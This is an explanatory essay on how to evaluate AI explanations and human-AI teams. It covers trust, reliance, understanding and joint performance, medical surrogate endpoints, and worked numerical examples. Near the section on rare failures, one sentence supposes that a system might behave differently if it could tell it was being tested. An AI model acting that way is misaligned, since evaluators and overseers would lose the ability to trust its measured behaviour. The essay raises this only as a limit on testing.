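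In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, such as "fake" or "genuine". In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain in creation tasks was not. Only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks, so the evidence that people and AI complement each other there is weak.

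Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks divide into parts more naturally than decision tasks do. For example, a person can decide what a picture should show and leave the routine detail to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, too few to show whether dividing tasks this way works better.

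The results also depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that used the same design for different tasks. In identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent alone, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent.

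Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to follow the AI. This is plausible, but the same pattern can arise if people tend to stick to their own answers. Suppose a person and a system are both right in 50 of 100 cases, both wrong in 10, and only one is right in the other 40. Suppose also that, in those 40 cases, the person keeps 90% of their own right answers but adopts only 60% of the system's.

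- If the system is right in 30 of the 40 disagreements, the person ends with 50 + 18 + 9 = 77 right answers. The system alone would get 80.
- If the person is right in 30 of them, the person ends with 50 + 27 + 6 = 83. The person alone would get 80.

The person judges advice in the same way both times, but the reluctance to switch lowers joint performance more when the system is usually right. Something similar may happen in radiology. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own. If both opinions are based on the same shadow on a scan, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions.

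Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same team published a larger review of generative AI, which produces text, images or code (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier review. The team had AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the results, and plans to keep updating the review.

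The main findings were similar. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding outlying experiments shrank the second effect to −0.20. The interval overlaps with the one from 2024, so these figures don't show that people and AI work together less well than before.

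Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone, so most experiments on generative AI can't show whether the person improved on what the AI would have produced on its own. The data may also contain errors, because the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. However, a second AI system rechecked the figures from 30 papers and found no errors.

In the newer review, the benefit over people working alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations. This seems to conflict with the earlier review and with Bansal and colleagues' results. However, the experiments with and without explanations also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, so the explanations may not be the cause. An experiment that shows the same advice with and without an explanation is better evidence about explanations. Results were also better in experiments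 that divided the work between person and AI, but this too is a comparison between experiments that differed in other ways.

### When accuracy rewards blind acceptance

If a system is better than the people using it, anything that makes them accept more of its advice can look helpful. For example, the nurse who made 74 correct decisions about moles would have made 80 by accepting all the AI's answers. In the first fake-review experiment above, telling people to accept every answer would have raised joint accuracy from 74.6 to 87 per cent if they had obeyed. An explanation that merely sounded authoritative might have a similar effect.

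Requiring complementary performance, where the person and system together do better than either alone, gives some protection against counting indiscriminate reliance as success. People who always accept a system's answers cannot beat the system, and people who choose at random between its answers and their own will, on average, score between the two. To beat both, people must choose well between the answers, combine them into a better one, or think more clearly about the case because of the advice.

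The explanation's own effect, *E* − *T*, has no such protection, because it can rise when people simply accept more advice.

Researchers can check for this by scoring the cases where the system is right separately from those where it is wrong, as Bansal and colleagues did. Suppose a system is right in 84 per cent of cases, and an explanation changes people's accuracy as follows:

| | Cases where the system is right | Cases where the system is wrong | All cases |
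|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 95% | 55% | 88.6% |
| Advice with explanation | 97% | 45% | 88.7% |

The overall score barely changes, even though people now miss more than half of the system's mistakes. A gain of 2 points on the many cases where the system is right offsets a loss of 10 points on the few where it is wrong.

Both scores are necessary, because people could do well on the system's mistakes by rejecting everything it says. The score for mistakes also tends to rest on few cases. In the beer task, for example, the AI was wrong about only 8 of the 50 reviews. Researchers can include more mistakes than the system would normally make, then weight the results to reflect its usual accuracy, but participants who often see a system fail may become more suspicious of it than they would be in ordinary use.

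### When people have little left to add

The more accurate a system is, the less a person can improve on it. If a system is right in 98 per cent of cases, a person can add at most 2 percentage points, and only by correcting every mistake without overruling any right answers.

Let *c* be the system's accuracy, *x* the share of its mistakes that the person corrects, and *y* the share of its right answers that the person changes to wrong ones. The person's contribution is:

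*T* − *S* = (1 − *c*)*x* − *cy*

Suppose the person corrects half of the system's mistakes, which would be impressive in many tasks. The table shows how many of its right answers they can spoil before they do more harm than good:

| Accuracy of the system | Most a person could add | Share of right answers the person can spoil and still break even |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30 points | 21% |
| 90% | 10 points | 5.6% |
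| 98% | 2 points | 1.0% |

Someone who corrects half of a system's mistakes but wrongly overrules 2 per cent of its right answers would lower the accuracy of the most accurate system from 98 to about 97 per cent. The same person would raise the accuracy of the 70 per cent system to almost 84 per cent.

Experiments also become less informative as systems become more accurate. In a test with 50 cases, a system with 98 per cent accuracy makes one mistake on average, so researchers can learn very little about whether an explanation helps people catch mistakes. If an explanation raised joint accuracy from 98 to 99 per cent, researchers would need about 2,300 decisions with the explanation and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, even if all the decisions were independent.

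Some systems outscore experts by a wide margin, at least in simulations. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for one such system, MAI-DxO. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system chooses step by step what to ask about a patient and which tests to order, adjusting as results come in. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that, on 304 complex cases from a medical journal, the system found the expected diagnosis 83 per cent of the time. Physicians found it 36 per cent of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22 per cent without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent.

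These figures compare the system with individual physicians who weren't using it, so they don't show what the two could do together. The system is wrong in 17 per cent of cases, and a physician choosing between its diagnosis and their own can correct only the errors where their own diagnosis is right. If physicians solve only cases that the system also solves, this choice can't raise accuracy above the system's 83 per cent. If their successes are unrelated to the system's, they will be right in about 36 per cent of the cases it gets wrong, and choosing the correct diagnosis whenever either has it would raise accuracy to about 89 per cent. A physician and the system might also reach a diagnosis together that neither would have reached alone.

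Joint performance therefore depends on how much the mistakes of the person and the system overlap, and on how well people can tell when they themselves are right. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) includes both factors in a mathematical model of the limits of joint performance. Neither factor measures trust. A physician may trust the system exactly as much as it deserves and still add nothing, because the system already solves every case the physician can solve.

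Researchers can leave room for improvement by choosing cases where people and the system perform about equally well, as Bansal and colleagues did. This makes it easier to compare explanations, but the results may not apply where the system is much better than its users.

People may also have to stay involved for legal, ethical or safety reasons even if they do not improve accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues think it is useful in such cases to compare the person and system together with the person alone, because the system cannot be left to work by itself. However, a person who accepts all of the system's answers again gets full credit in that comparison.

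### What counts as performance

Joint performance also depends on which result researchers measure. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of more than 100,000 software developers. The study covered tools that suggest code as a developer types, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that complete tasks on their own. Using all three raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but developers who used AI started only 50 per cent more projects and released only 30 per cent more software than those who didn't.

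The figure for coding includes agents that work on their own, but the figure for releases does not, because these agents cannot release software directly. Without them, coding activity rose by 140 per cent, which still means developers did about 85 per cent more coding for each release (2.4 / 1.3 = 1.85). The researchers attribute the gap to work that people still had to do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a product for release.

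They also found that the number of new apps in four popular app stores had increased since early 2025, without a matching rise in downloads or reviews. A researcher could therefore report a very large benefit, a moderate one or none, depending on whether they counted code, releases or downloads. The right measure depends on the purpose. The amount of code is a reasonable measure of whether a tool speeds up typing, but a poor one of whether customers get more useful software.

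Even when everyone agrees on the task, errors can differ greatly in importance. Vaccaro and colleagues give the examples of medical scans and bail decisions, where a rare error can be extremely costly, and suggest weighting errors by their expected cost. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have skin cancer:

| | Missed cancers | Unnecessary referrals | Accuracy | Cost if a missed cancer counts as 50 unnecessary referrals |
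|---|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 4 | 30 | 96.6% | 230 |
| Nurse with system | 1 | 80 | 91.9% | 130 |

The nurse lowers accuracy but makes the results much better when errors are weighted by how serious they are. The results are still better as long as a missed cancer counts as more than about 17 unnecessary referrals. The clinic has to choose this weight before it knows the results, or it could pick one that favours the option it prefers.

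Time matters too. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, some participants said that the highlighted words helped them read reviews faster. The researchers compared only accuracy, so their results don't show whether explanations saved time. Participants took about 17 seconds per review. If highlights had cut this to 12 seconds without affecting accuracy, 50 reviews would have taken 10 minutes instead of about 14. But researchers should report time alongside accuracy, because people can finish fastest by accepting every answer without reading the review.

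Joint performance during an experiment also doesn't show how well people will do later without the system. An explanation might teach a botany student to recognise leaves, or the student might stop studying them because the answer is always on the screen. In either case, the student could score equally well with the system. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues note that their results do not cover learning or skill retention. They cite research by Bastani and colleagues in high school mathematics showing that generative AI can harm learning.

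To measure how using a system affects people's own skill, researchers can have one group practise with the system, a second practise with the system and its explanations, and a third practise alone. Some weeks later, all three groups do new cases without help. If the second group does better than the first, people have learned something about the task from the explanations. If both do worse than the third, using the system has deprived them of practice. How much these effects matter depends on how often people will have to work without the system, for instance when it is offline or when they need to check its answers independently.

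## Whether understanding and performance can replace trust

Davis and colleagues want researchers to judge explanations by their usefulness in a task instead of by their effect on trust. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The purpose of explanations is to help people use AI systems well.
2. Researchers cannot measure trust well enough to show that it is appropriate.
3. Tests of understanding and joint performance have right answers, so researchers can score them.
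4. An explanation that improves those scores also brings people closer to what appropriate trust was supposed to achieve, which is good use of the system.
5. So researchers should measure understanding and joint performance instead of trust.

Davis and colleagues think trust matters, but they oppose making it the target. They warn that an explanation designed to increase trust could mislead people by hiding what a system can't do. They expect trust to grow as people use a reliable and helpful system, and they would measure it only in long studies of whole systems in real use.

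*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more when they saw misleading explanations than when they saw truthful ones that revealed the bias.

Scores for understanding and performance can also become misleading targets. For example, an explanation can improve people's predictions of a system's output just by revealing that output.

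### How far the premises hold

The premise about the purpose of explanations fits most of the uses that Davis and colleagues list, such as finding a model's faults, choosing between models and working with one. It fits less well when someone uses a system to assess another person, such as a loan applicant.

Davis and colleagues also deny that explanations have value in themselves. They compare explanations to charts, which researchers evaluate by what people can do with them. But an explanation can be useful and still misdescribe how the system reached its answer. A tenant may win back a deposit using reasons the chatbot gave, even though those reasons played no part in producing its answer, and a test of usefulness would not detect this.

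The premise about measuring trust is strong because trust questionnaires agree poorly with one another. Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*, add that even a consistent score would be hard to use. Nobody can say what a trust rating of 5 out of 7 means, or whether the step from 5 to 6 is the same size as the step from 4 to 5. The same rating may also mean different things for a self-driving car whose mistake would cause a delay and one whose mistake would kill a passenger.

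However, researchers can still compare people's estimates of a system's accuracy with its actual accuracy, which covers one part of appropriate trust.

The premise about right answers holds for many tasks, though not for personal or moral advice. Even when a task has right answers, an experiment can be inconclusive. With 20 people in each group, it would miss a medium-sized benefit from an explanation about two times in three. A study that finds no significant difference between people with and without the explanation therefore may not refute the hypothesis that the explanation is useful, although Davis and colleagues say it does.

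The argument therefore depends mainly on the fourth premise, that better scores indicate better use of the system.

### How substitute measures fail in medicine

Medical researchers have a similar problem. Finding out whether a drug prevents deaths can take years and thousands of patients, so they often measure something that changes sooner, called a surrogate endpoint.

Blood pressure is a successful surrogate. Trials had amply shown that lowering it reduces the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Ellenberg (1993) explains in *Surrogate endpoints* that researchers testing a new blood pressure drug therefore needed to show only that it lowered blood pressure.

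Irregular heartbeats were a disastrous stand-in for the risk of death. People who have them are more likely to die of heart disease, and some drugs suppress them. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* describes a trial in which 1,498 patients who had survived a heart attack received one of two such drugs or a placebo. The researchers stopped the trial early, after patients had taken part for an average of ten months, because the risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs as on the placebo.

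*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses the example to illustrate the "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, therefore requires more than a correlation. A surrogate has to capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. In simplified form:

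P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

This means that once researchers know a patient's surrogate measurement, they learn nothing more about the likely outcome from knowing which treatment the patient received. Tumour size fails this test if a cancer drug shrinks tumours but has life-threatening side effects, because two patients with equally small tumours may have different chances of survival depending on whether they took the drug.

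A surrogate is also valid only for particular treatments. Prentice notes that blood pressure might be a good surrogate for comparing blood pressure drugs, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, understanding might predict the benefits of one kind of explanation well and those of another poorly.

Few surrogates could pass this test exactly. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a "probably unrealistic" standard. A more practical method is to compare many trials and see whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more.

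In research on explanations, the explanation is the treatment, understanding is the surrogate, and good use of the system is the outcome. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues list three ways the paradox can arise, and each could happen with explanations:

- The treatment affects the outcome by another route. An explanation may teach people how a system works but distract them from the case in front of them, as the visible formula for apartment prices seems to have done.
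- Something else affects both the surrogate and the outcome. People who are good with numbers may understand a pricing model better and also estimate prices better, even if understanding the model doesn't help.
- The treatment affects the surrogate in some people and the outcome in others. Novices may learn about a system from an explanation without deciding any better, while experts learn nothing and make more mistakes because the explanation distracts them.

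Hoffman and colleagues suggest measuring performance alone once it proves to correlate with the quality of people's mental models. Differences in skill could also undermine this suggestion. If skilled people do better on both tests, the correlation would not show whether a better mental model would improve anyone's performance.

Joint performance is less vulnerable to these problems because good decisions are a large part of what appropriate trust is meant to achieve. But a score from a twenty-minute experiment is still a proxy for how well people will do over months of work.

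### Better understanding and worse decisions

An explanation could improve understanding and still lower joint performance. In a hypothetical example, pharmacists use a program to check whether prescriptions are safe. Half of them also see an explanation of each answer, which lists the drug interactions the program considered. Researchers test how well all the pharmacists can predict the program's answers to new cases, then divide each group into lower and higher scorers.

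| | Program's answers predicted correctly | Right decisions about prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation, lower scorers | 50% | 84% |
| No explanation, higher scorers | 70% | 92% |
| **No explanation, average** | **60%** | **88%** |
| Explanation, lower scorers | 65% | 80% |
| Explanation, higher scorers | 85% | 88% |
| **Explanation, average** | **75%** | **84%** |

The explanation raises average understanding by 15 points and lowers the share of correct decisions by 4 points. Perhaps pharmacists read the explanation instead of the patient's notes, and so miss allergies that the program overlooked.

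In both groups, the pharmacists who understand the program better make better decisions. In the group without explanations, those who score 20 points higher on understanding make the right decision 8 percentage points more often. A researcher who had only that group's results would expect a 15-point gain in understanding to raise the share of right decisions by 6 points, to 94 per cent, but the actual share is 84 per cent.

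If understanding does improve decisions at this rate, the explanation raises the share of correct decisions by 6 points through better understanding but lowers it by 10 points through distraction. The results also fail Prentice's test. At the rate seen without explanations, pharmacists who predict 65 per cent of the program's answers should make 90 per cent of their decisions correctly, but with the explanation they make only 80 per cent correctly.

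An explanation could also improve decisions without improving understanding of the system, for instance by drawing a pharmacist's attention to an allergy. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) describes an experiment in which two kinds of explanation raised average scores on a classification task from .780 to .825 and .815. People's ratings of how well they understood the AI did not differ significantly between the groups, but these ratings measure only perceived understanding, and a test of actual understanding might have found a difference.

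### Testing the same explanations on both tasks

Buçinca and colleagues tested two kinds of explanation on a simulation task and on real decisions. Participants saw photographs of 24 plates of food, each with a question about whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI got 75 per cent of the plates right.

One kind of explanation showed four plates that the AI considered similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Both could expose an error. For example, the similar plates could reveal that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

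In the simulation task, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. The researchers told them the true fat content to test their knowledge of the AI, not of food. In the other experiment, 102 people answered the questions about fat themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's answers with both kinds of explanation.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: AI's answers predicted correctly | 64% | 64% |
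| Simulation: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Decisions: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decisions: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Decisions: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |

When people made real decisions, the similar plates helped them catch significantly more of the AI's mistakes. The simulation scores did not reflect this difference. Trust ratings were also misleading, because people making real decisions trusted the AI more when they saw the list of ingredients. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same design and got the same main results.

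The researchers suggest that simulation tasks force people to study the explanations, whereas people making decisions can ignore an explanation that takes effort and accept the AI's answer. Participants in the simulation task found the list of ingredients more demanding than the similar plates. In a third study, 11 people thought aloud while making real decisions, and eight of them preferred the similar plates, as most people in the simulation task had. Thinking aloud may have made them pay more attention to the explanations.

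The experiment is weaker evidence against tests of understanding in general. Participants predicted each of the AI's answers while looking at an explanation of the same case, so they may have worked out many answers without learning how the AI behaved. A test on new cases, without explanations, might have been a better guide to their decisions.

Overall joint performance would not have shown the difference either. Participants' accuracy across all 24 plates did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation. By a rough calculation, it was 74 and 73 per cent. The difference appeared only when the researchers separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Each participant saw only three wrong answers with each kind of explanation, so the figures of 63 and 48 per cent are each based on about 195 decisions.

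Some researchers defend simulation tasks as a first test. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) accepts that success in them may not carry over to how well people and AI perform together, but calls the ability to predict an AI's decisions "a minimal requirement". *CoAX* (2026) likewise treats understanding an AI's predictions as necessary for working with it effectively.

An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't let people predict the AI's answers. Someone can see from the pictures that the AI has mistaken churros for fries, and overrule it, without being able to predict its answer for the next plate. Simulation tasks are more useful for working out why an explanation succeeds or fails than for ruling it out.

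### Whether people will use the system

In most experiments, participants have to work with the system. Outside the laboratory, a doctor can choose not to use a program, and measures of understanding and joint performance do not show whether the doctor is willing to use it. Benk and colleagues note that many people consider trust critical to the adoption of AI for this reason.

People's willingness to use a system can matter as much as its performance. Suppose one program would improve doctors' accuracy by 10 points, but they use it for only 20 per cent of patients. Another would improve it by 4 points, and they use it for 90 per cent. If the benefit is the same for every patient, the programs improve overall accuracy by 2 and 3.6 points respectively. An experiment that required doctors to use each program for every patient would rank the first higher, even though the second helps more in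 practice.

Davis and colleagues could reply that trust comes from experience with a useful system. This is plausible for doctors who try the program, but those who never open it gain no such experience. Researchers could instead offer the program as an option and record how often doctors choose it. That would measure adoption without a trust questionnaire, but it wouldn't explain why some doctors refuse. They may distrust the program or find it too slow to load, and asking about their attitude would help tell these reasons apart.

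### People judged by a system they do not use

When a bank's program refuses someone a loan, that person and the program have no joint task, so there is no joint performance to measure. Davis and colleagues call such people "imposed users" and propose testing them instead by asking what they would have to change to get a better result, or whether the refusal came from incorrect data, biased data or bad inference. An explanation that helped people answer these questions correctly would be useful to them.

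These tests are a good but partial reply. An applicant may know exactly what to change and still have reason to think the bank's rules are unfair. They may also have no way to find out how the program treats other applicants.

In *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 seminar, Stumpf, Teso and Daly consider joint performance and reliance irrelevant when someone audits a system, for example for fairness. They give more weight to how well the auditor understands the system and how faithfully the explanations describe it. The auditor may still lack right answers to compare the system's decisions with. When a bank refuses a loan, for example, nobody knows whether the applicant would have repaid it.

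Stumpf and colleagues also include the auditor's trust in the system among the most important measures. This makes sense only if the audit finds that the system deserves trust. An explanation that leads an auditor to discover discrimination has succeeded, even though the auditor should then trust the system less.

### When people can neither understand nor check

Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, argue that people will sometimes have to trust AI because nobody can explain its answer to them in time. In their mathematical model, an explainer has to connect a new idea to something the listener already knows. The explainer tries one concept after another without knowing in advance which ones the listener shares. If the explainer has *N* concepts and the listener shares *K* of them, the average number of attempts needed is:

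*N* / (*K* + 1)

If the listener shares nine of 300 concepts, this comes to 30 attempts. If there is time for only ten, 73 per cent of explanations fail. The model assumes that both parties are honest, want the explanation to succeed and communicate perfectly, so these failures come from the search alone.

Giving up early can also be rational. Suppose a successful explanation is worth ten minutes of a doctor's time, and each attempt takes three minutes. If the doctor considers every possible number of concepts shared with the AI equally likely, the chance of success is about 1/2 on the first attempt, 1/3 after one failure and 1/4 after two. The expected benefit falls from 5 minutes to 3.3 and then to 2.5, which is less than the three minutes an attempt takes. The doctor should therefore stop after two failures, even though the third attempt might have worked.

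Truong and colleagues consider trust a poor substitute for explanation, because people who accept an answer without understanding it cannot adapt it to new situations. They also worry that people may come to trust language models because of convincing but false explanations. They recommend independent checks and records of past reliability, and compare this approach to people's trust in calculators.

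The recommendation partly supports Davis and colleagues, since a record of reliability is a measure of performance. A patient who can't check a diagnosis can still rely on a program that other people have tested. But scores for understanding and performance may not show whether the patient's trust is warranted by that record or comes from an attractive brochure, so researchers have to measure trust to find out.

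### Failures too rare to appear in an experiment

A system can do well in an experiment and still fail badly on rare occasions. Suppose it makes no serious errors in 300 independent cases. If its true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 per cent. The experiment can therefore rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only error rates above about 1 per cent. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 cases without a serious error.

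Harm from rare errors can outweigh an improvement in ordinary performance. If a system makes a serious error once in 1,000 cases, an experiment with 300 cases has only a 26 per cent chance of including one. If each serious error does as much harm as 50 ordinary ones, together they do as much harm as 5 extra ordinary errors per 100 cases, which would more than cancel a 3-point gain in accuracy.

Measuring trust would not solve this problem. After 300 cases without a serious error, people would probably report high trust for the same reason that their joint performance with the system looked good. Understanding may help more, because someone who knows what a system relies on can foresee a failure that hasn't happened yet. Without that understanding, researchers have to test unusual cases deliberately or keep recording errors after people start using the system.

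A system might also behave differently if it could tell it was being tested, in which case adding more test cases would not show how it behaves in real use.

### Adding up trust or doing without it

Benk and colleagues propose two alternatives to the usual single trust rating and illustrate both with the example of a clinic where an AI system looks for small fractures in X-rays. Doctors, patients and engineers all deal with the system, directly or through one another.

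One alternative is to measure trust in each of these relationships at several points and combine the results, for example as a weighted average. This would include people whom most experiments leave out, and could help the clinic find where trust is low.

However, calculating this weighted total requires a valid way to measure trust in every relationship and a good reason for each weight. Benk and colleagues acknowledge that both are open problems. When a doctor and a patient discuss the AI's finding, it is unclear who is trusting whom. The total can also hide what the clinic most needs to know, for instance that doctors trust the system and patients do not.

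The other option is for researchers to stop defining and measuring trust, and instead measure things that help people work well with a system, such as how useful its explanations are and how well people can challenge its answers. For example, a patient whose hand isn't swollen may doubt that it is broken. The doctor shows them the fracture on the X-ray, explains that a break this small need not cause swelling, and finds similar images from other patients.

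Benk and colleagues suggest recording how many exchanges this takes, how long the two need to agree, and how much the patient's confidence in the competence of the doctor and AI changes. But confidence in competence is one of the main beliefs behind trust, so this proposal still partly measures trust. Quick agreement is also not always good, since the patient may be tired of arguing rather than convinced by the evidence.

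### Measuring all four separately

Researchers can use more than one measure. Stumpf and colleagues define trust, reliance, understanding and joint performance separately, and choose among them according to the purpose of the explanation. They also recommend comparing how well people think they understand a system with how well they do on a test.

Reporting the measures separately would let readers distinguish explanations that a single score might confuse. Suppose four explanations of the same system have these effects:

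| Trust | Reliance | Understanding | Joint performance | A possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | Unchanged | Lower | The explanation persuades people to accept wrong answers |
| Lower | Lower | Higher | Higher | It reveals weaknesses that people had overlooked |
| Unchanged | Higher | Unchanged | Higher | It makes correct answers easier to confirm |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Higher | Lower | It teaches people about the system but distracts them from the task |

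A researcher who measured only trust would prefer the explanation that persuades people to accept wrong answers. If they measured only understanding, they could not tell the explanation that reveals weaknesses from the one that distracts people. Each pattern could have other causes, so the researcher would still need to test the proposed reasons.

Trust and reliance are hard to measure separately. Stumpf and colleagues say that the two are fundamentally different, but they recommend measuring both by having people bet on a system. A bet is a behaviour, and people may place one because they trust the system or because they enjoy taking risks.

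Using more measures also makes a false positive more likely. If an explanation has no effect and a researcher tests four independent measures at the usual 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19 per cent. Researchers can guard against this by naming their main measure before they see the data. For a tool that supports diagnosis, the main measure would usually be joint performance, reported separately for cases where the system is right and cases where it is wrong.
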